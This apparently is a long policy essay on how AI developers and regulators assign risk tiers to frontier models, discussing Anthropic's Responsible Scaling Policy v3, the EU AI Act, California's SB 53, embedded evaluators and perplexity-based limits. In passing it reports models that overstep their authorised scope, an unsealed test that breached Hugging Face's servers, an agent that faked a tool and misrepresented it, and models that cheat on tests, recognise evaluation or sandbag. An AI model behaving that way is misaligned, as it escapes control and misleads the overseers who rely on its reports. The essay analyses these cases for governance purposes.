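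Part of this gap may close as novices get better at prompting and models make fewer mistakes. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results come from mid-2025 models used by people with little practice, so they are a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

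### Proof that arrives late

That delay is the most serious problem for the evidence-first rule. Hong's team finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models. If companies had kept every model in the lower tier until such a trial showed danger, they would have sold a full generation of models without extra safeguards and then got an inconclusive result about the previous generation. Running trials more often would help. Ho and Berg suggest a laboratory study every six months, but note that even a good study could overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would lack, or understate it by ending too soon.

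Waiting for evidence from real attacks would be worse. Biological attacks are rare, so years without one would be weak evidence that models hadn't made them easier, and a single successful attack could be the catastrophe the tier is meant to prevent.

The rule also needs a definition of proof. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Without a standard, a developer can respond to any worrying trial by asking for a larger or more realistic one, and a low tier can last as long as a precautionary high one. Peppin and colleagues' demand for rigour is reasonable advice about which experiments to run, but as a rule for setting tiers it favours the lower tier whenever the science is slow, and it is very slow in biology.

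Waiting for evidence is more practical in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can build a copy of a company's network, set a model loose in it and see within days whether the attack works, without recruiting novices or growing cells. A developer that ran such tests often, with enough effort and sealed off from real systems, could reasonably wait for a demonstration before raising the tier. In July 2026, an OpenAI test that was not fully sealed off produced its demonstration on Hugging Face's servers.

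## The case for rating the risk that remains after safeguards

The precautionary and evidence-first rules both base a model's tier on what it can do. Some developers and researchers would rather rate remaining risk, the risk left once the safeguards are in place. They think a capability tier measures the wrong thing, because the danger also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic moved towards this view when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

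### Equal capability, unequal risk

Suppose two companies have models that score the same on every weapons test, so both belong in the same tier. The first company sells its model to 10 million people, 20 of whom want to build a weapon. Its filters stop 19 of them, so one gets help. The second company has no filters but gives access to only 5,000 scientists. If would-be attackers are as common among the scientists as among the first company's customers, the expected number who get help is 0.01, a hundredth of the first company's figure.

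Now suppose the second company guards its files badly, and thieves have a one in ten chance each year of copying the model and posting it online, where all 20 attackers can use it. That adds an expected two attackers a year. The second company now has about twice the remaining risk of the first, although neither model's capability has changed. These figures are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating any of them.

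In a joint system card, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. A tier based on the underlying model's capability would be the same for both.

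### Thresholds, risk assessments and safety cases

Under a capability threshold, a developer must apply safeguards chosen in advance if a model has a certain ability. A risk assessment starts with a way that harm could happen, then estimates the risk that remains given how much the model would help, who might try to cause the harm, and what would stop them. A safety case uses similar evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which requires deciding what "safe enough" means.

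Anthropic distinguished risk reports from safety cases in an early pilot report on sabotage by its own models. It called the document a risk report because it was not arguing that it had achieved a specific level of risk set in advance. A safety case fails if it concludes that the risk is too high, but a risk report can reach that conclusion and still serve its purpose.

The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) combines several claims. One is about what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a model that is subtly misaligned. Another is Anthropic's conclusion, from alignment tests before release, that its models have no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. No single score determines the rating, and a reader who rejects one claim has to judge how much of the argument still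 holds.

### What replaced Anthropic's fixed levels

Anthropic (2026) dropped the fixed AI Safety Levels in version 3.0 and said in the announcement that its capability thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with Opus 4, it had applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

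The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

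Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps capability thresholds but changes the consequences of reaching them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It uses the old level names only as labels for protections already in place. Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological".

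| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use non-novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as the current ASL-3 set | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: replaces scarce expertise needed to develop novel weapons | Protections of the same strength over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | The same kind of argument, covering well-resourced attackers too |
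| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | An account of the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially likelier |
| Automated research: could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments and published findings | A strong argument covering users, thieves, company insiders and the models themselves |

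Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every public model, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must give the evidence on capability and behaviour, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and analyse the "remaining absolute risk". Anthropic also discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and must then rate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

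The word "absolute" means that Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant risk even when its own contribution is limited because rivals already offer similar models. It may still use a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide.

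### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy included what the company called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that wording. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

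Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. A model that crossed CB-2 without adequate safeguards would trigger neither promise unless it had also crossed the research threshold. In the April notes to version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

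The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and from the second version on, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They still think something was lost, because a pause would have shown convincingly that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that rates the risk as unacceptable and then defends the release would not have the same effect.

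### CB-1, CB-2 and Mythos 5

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, against both weapons thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of the assessment, says the company thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. The model could save even experts substantial time and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic applied classifiers, access controls and protections against theft, and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

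On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now a model must "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have, and enable a team with millions of dollars and well-trained recent PhDs to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish.

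The revised threshold requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is a higher bar than the old requirement of giving significant help. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, far less than the old wording required.

About two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5. It treated the model as having crossed CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, though it called the second judgement much less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but maintained that they did not meet the new definition. Under the old definition, this admission would have made it much harder to deny that the models had crossed CB-2, although Anthropic could still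 have argued about the scale of the damage.

Changing the definition affected what Anthropic had to do, since its plan for CB-2 extends the protections to more uses, but it did not change the risk from Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the same August report, the company rated the risk from both novel and non-novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

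### Release decisions that did not follow from a tier

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but decided not to release it publicly, giving it instead to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic cited the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason and stated that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy could hardly have required it, because version 3.0 had no threshold for cyber attacks and earlier versions had only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment.

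The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, accuses the company of missing the deadline for this. In its update on misalignment, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought posed no significant danger at this level of capability but would be unacceptable with a more capable model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of an ability its policy did not cover, so neither a capability threshold nor the published risk rating explains the restriction.

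In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did not attribute the decision to a new capability tier. It had already begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, even though it rated that model Critical for cybersecurity, the top tier. Capability still matters, since overstepping is more dangerous in a model that can break into computers, but a tier based on capability alone would not have distinguished the two models.

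### Arguing the risk down

Critics object that remaining risk is harder to measure than capability and easier to understate. An estimate of remaining risk includes all the uncertainty about what the model can do. It also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how long the filters will hold, whether anyone will steal the model, and what the model will do unprompted. A developer that wants to release a very capable model can acknowledge its capability and still rate the risk "low" by making favourable assumptions about these other factors.

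Anthropic's February report made one such assumption, apparently without anyone noticing. The Next Web reported that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

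Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap very probably caused no harm but makes other undiscovered problems more likely. In August it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Its estimate of what the models could do had not changed, but it had been wrong about who could use them without filters.

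The ratings are also imprecise, because the policy sets no numbers for "low" and "very low". In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low as well, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. That was a cautious choice, but another company could have kept the old rating on the same evidence.

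METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments support part of the criticism. METR (2026) found significant problems with the analytical rigour of the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support a rating of very low. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model having been public for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer does not have when deciding whether to release a model.

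Those who favour rating the remaining risk reply that thresholds involve just as much judgement, but hide it. Whether Opus 4 had reached its threshold was a matter of opinion too, and the public learned only Anthropic's decision from the tier. The faulty filters are also evidence against fixed levels. The gap opened in May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, so for most of a year its models were officially at the correct level while some users had no biological filters. Anthropic disclosed this in a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had doubted the value of these reports, admits that those doubts were wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it had no duty to reveal.

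A detailed argument is also easier to correct than a tier. METR could reject the section on automated research and still accept the conclusion on sabotage, whereas a tier gives a reviewer only one decision to dispute. This reply is convincing when the developer publishes the argument and an independent reviewer checks it. When a company publishes only the word "low", outsiders learn less than they would from a capability tier, because "low" could describe a weak model or a powerful one behind good filters.

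### Publishing both results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, propose that developers test each model with and without safeguards so that its capability stays visible. The test without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. The test with safeguards shows how often the public version complies with dangerous requests, including when people try to trick it.

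The two results combine in four ways. A model that has no dangerous abilities and refuses reliably is probably safe even to publish for download. A model with no dangerous abilities but weak refusals may still be safe to release, but the developer needs to fix the refusals before a more capable model arrives. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be suitable for controlled access through the developer's servers, but its weights must stay secret. A dangerous model with weak refusals should not be released at all until it has better safeguards.

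*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on four models that have long since been replaced. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15%. On these tests, o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o was much more likely to help an attacker. The cut-offs used to sort the models, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary, and the results are now useful only as an illustration.

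Bowen and colleagues would publish the capability score separately, so refusals could not lower it. This avoids the problem OpenAI complained about in its own old system, that a model which refuses test questions looks weaker than it is. They accept that the test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on possible harm, because people keep finding new ways around refusals. The test also covers only harm that a user asks for. It would miss a model that exceeds its authority during an ordinary task, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, or a filter that is switched off only for contractors.

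## The case for having outsiders set or check the tier

A developer that rates its own model's capability or remaining risk has a financial interest in the result, because it pays for the safeguards the tier requires. At OpenAI's Critical tier, those safeguards can mean halting development.

A developer's commercial interests can influence its choice of tier even if nobody lies. Most thresholds are worded loosely enough that the same evidence can support either of two tiers, and a company with a product to sell has a reason to prefer the lower one. It can choose the lower tier repeatedly without making any single decision that looks indefensible. The developer also writes the definitions. When Anthropic revised its upper weapons threshold shortly before releasing Mythos 5, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the change was a sincere correction or a convenient one.

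Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that rates its model cautiously puts itself at a disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. An outside body could hold every developer to the same rule. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned on the same day that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself.

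The argument is a reason to expect bias in doubtful cases, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both assigned higher tiers as a precaution, even though this put them at some disadvantage. The argument also doesn't settle what the outsiders should do. They could write the thresholds, run the tests, assign the tier, or only check that the company followed its own rules, and existing laws differ on this.

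### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has an official "systemic risk" tier for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from intruders.

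Because capability is hard to measure, the Act starts by presuming that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

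The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A model trained so inefficiently that it performs far below the leading models could plausibly qualify. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, whereas under a company's own framework, critics usually have to show that a rating is wrong, and they have less information than the company.

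The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait at least another six months before asking again. This process for removing a designation is clearer than any Anthropic or OpenAI ever gave for lowering their precautionary tiers.

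The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the source code.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for some ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train today could have an equally capable successor at the 10^25 threshold in two years, and below it soon afterwards. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, although a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems. Conversely, a large model is over the threshold even if it is mediocre.

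The number is easy to calculate, hard to dispute, and available before anyone has tested the model, so it is a reasonable trigger for scrutiny, with exceptions in both directions. It would be a bad way to decide whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the Act doesn't use it for that. The Act puts all models with systemic risk in one class, however much they differ. The three tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework make finer distinctions within that class, but OpenAI still assigns those tiers itself.

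### How a provider can declare a use not high-risk

The AI Act classifies uses through a separate procedure that does not consider training compute. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A provider whose system has a listed use may still declare the system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, prepare material for someone else's assessment, or flag departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

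The provider alone assesses whether a system's use is high-risk, but it must document the assessment before selling the system and show it to the national authority on request. An authority with good reason to doubt the assessment can evaluate the system. If it concludes that the use is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the full requirements, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

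Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law. Overturning a provider's assessment will have little practical effect before those dates, but the procedure would suit capability tiers. A company could keep rating its own models, as long as it recorded its reasons and an authority could reverse the result.

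### What California makes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) lets developers set their own thresholds and tiers. Since January 2026, it has required every developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has a potentially catastrophic capability, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators.

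A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model and state how far outsiders took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

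Suppose a company's framework requires an expert review whenever a model scores above 80% on some test. If the company skips the review for a model that scores 85%, it violates SB 53. If it had set the line at 95%, it could have released the same model without a review and still complied. A developer can therefore violate SB 53 by ignoring its own procedure, but not by adopting one that is too lenient. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether OpenAI followed its own procedure, specifically whether the model had the safeguards that the company's framework required.

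Enforcement has the unwelcome effect of making precise promises riskier, because the attorney general can enforce exact numbers more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The law partly counters this by requiring the company to publish changes to its framework, so readers can at least see when it replaces a firm promise with a vague one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, notes that California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework, system cards and summaries of their tests. (The New York law takes effect in January 2027.) Anthropic wanted federal law to add regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

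The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan for outside evaluation. Evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and they would be rated and assigned to companies to discourage companies from picking the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators addresses the conflict of interest, because an auditor who depends on the company for repeat business has much the same incentive as the company's own staff. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, and the government could block risky models.

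### Evaluators inside the company

The most ambitious voluntary measure is the embedded evaluator, an independent person who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic chief Dario Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what others did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic.

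Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

An embedded evaluator can find faults that ordinary testing would miss. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors for eleven months. The filters still worked on normal accounts, so testing Claude through one would not have revealed the problem, but an evaluator who could read the company's settings might have noticed it sooner.

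Even a conventional outside test can reveal something that the tier doesn't convey. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent made its own substitute for a biological design tool and presented it as the real tool. This made the agent look less competent than its High tier suggested, and also less honest. A customer with no interest in weapons would still want to know about the apparent dishonesty.

The arrangement worked in this case because OpenAI chose to invite the testers and to publish that result in its own system card. A company can narrow or end voluntary access, so this kind of arrangement offers the least protection when the findings are most damaging.

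Outsiders also have trouble verifying a company's account of its own restraint. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a small argument for legal duties, since even a critic trusts a claim more when the company could be punished for making it up.

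### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safeguards.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek trade press, describes a proposal by the head of Anthropic. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out compulsory tests. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or use, so the developer's own assessment would no longer be final.

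The proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. In a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Tech Trenches notes that the trial exempts safety and security research, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

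Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable in civil courts for harm they cause, even if they have met every requirement. If a correct tier protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have even more reason to get the lower tier approved and then stop checking whether it was right.

When Amodei first called for mandatory testing, in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is partly fair, because large companies can afford audits that small ones can't. Limits based on compute and revenue, like California's, remove most of that problem by exempting small developers.

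Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads the five principles as a minimum and considers even the best current practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate".

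A developer that helps write the law on outside checks has the same conflict of interest as one that rates its own models, and Anthropic's record on legislation also gives some reason for caution. In October, a bill the company had written leaked, and safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

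### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, published hours after Amodei's essay, proposes two principles. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI's own framework already works somewhat like this, but the new thresholds would apply to all developers.

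OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a statistic Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained on a huge amount of text to assign a probability to each possible next token. To score it, the developer takes a text the model has not seen, finds the probability *p* the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages −log *p* over the text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is about the same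 as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that later techniques mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The table uses the approximate figures from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Its middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

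| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Regular solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In September, he already hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring.

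A clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that perplexity stays the same if a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity for this reason.

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity, and Mint's *Explained* repeats them. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

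The third problem is the most serious one for using perplexity to set risk tiers. Thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI was treating its leading models as High in biology. A tier based on perplexity alone would hardly have distinguished GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He compared downloadable reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity and tracked their scores on a broad index of capabilities over time. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure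 that it is, and companies facing a cap would presumably put more effort into the later stages of training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for them. He also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

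PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubts the scores are comparable between companies, and that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The DeepMind objection is weaker, because Pachocki offers perplexity as a sign that new abilities may be about to appear, not as proof of accuracy. He did not set a first limit or a date.

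The lack of comparability between companies' scores is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Embedded evaluators could run the measurement at each company on the same confidential text and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's scores, because they come from private code, as InfoCom notes in its report on the proposal, citing TechCrunch.

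OpenAI's statement also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It says that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". If each company interprets them for itself, the conflict of interest will remain even though the thresholds are shared. Amodei's plan is stronger on this point because someone other than the developer could say no.

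### Limits on outside testers

Outside testers are currently short of time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after the Hugging Face breach, reports that some now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer caps its use, so they reach the limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

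Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes much of this to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may get less time with the next model. A reader of a favourable outside report therefore has to ask how much the testers saw and whether they could be blunt without risking future access.

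These are good reasons to discount a brief, invited test, but not to leave the tier to the developer. A law could guarantee access and a minimum period for testing, and developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator relied on one client. Anthropic's June plan to assign evaluators would also make it harder for a company to punish criticism. None of this would help much unless the evaluators had enough skilled staff, and the companies they evaluate compete for the same people.

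Chan says models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. This lowers confidence in every tier, whether a developer or an outsider assigns it. Developers still have an advantage over outsiders who receive the finished model a few days before release, because they can examine the model throughout its training.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release now comes too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. An outside check before the public launch couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's proposed law would also cover internal training and use.

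## How well tests show what a model can do

How a developer should set a tier depends partly on how far it can trust the tests. A company that waits for evidence before raising the tier relies on testers to find any dangerous ability the model has, while one that raises it as a precaution allows for the possibility that they will miss something. Rating the remaining risk also depends on the tests, because any such estimate starts with what the model can do. Outside evaluators mostly use the same kinds of tests as the companies they check.

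### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, though people may still argue about how often it would succeed and how closely the exercise resembles a real attack. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The testers may also have used a version that refuses such tasks, or the model might have failed on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them trying this spontaneously.

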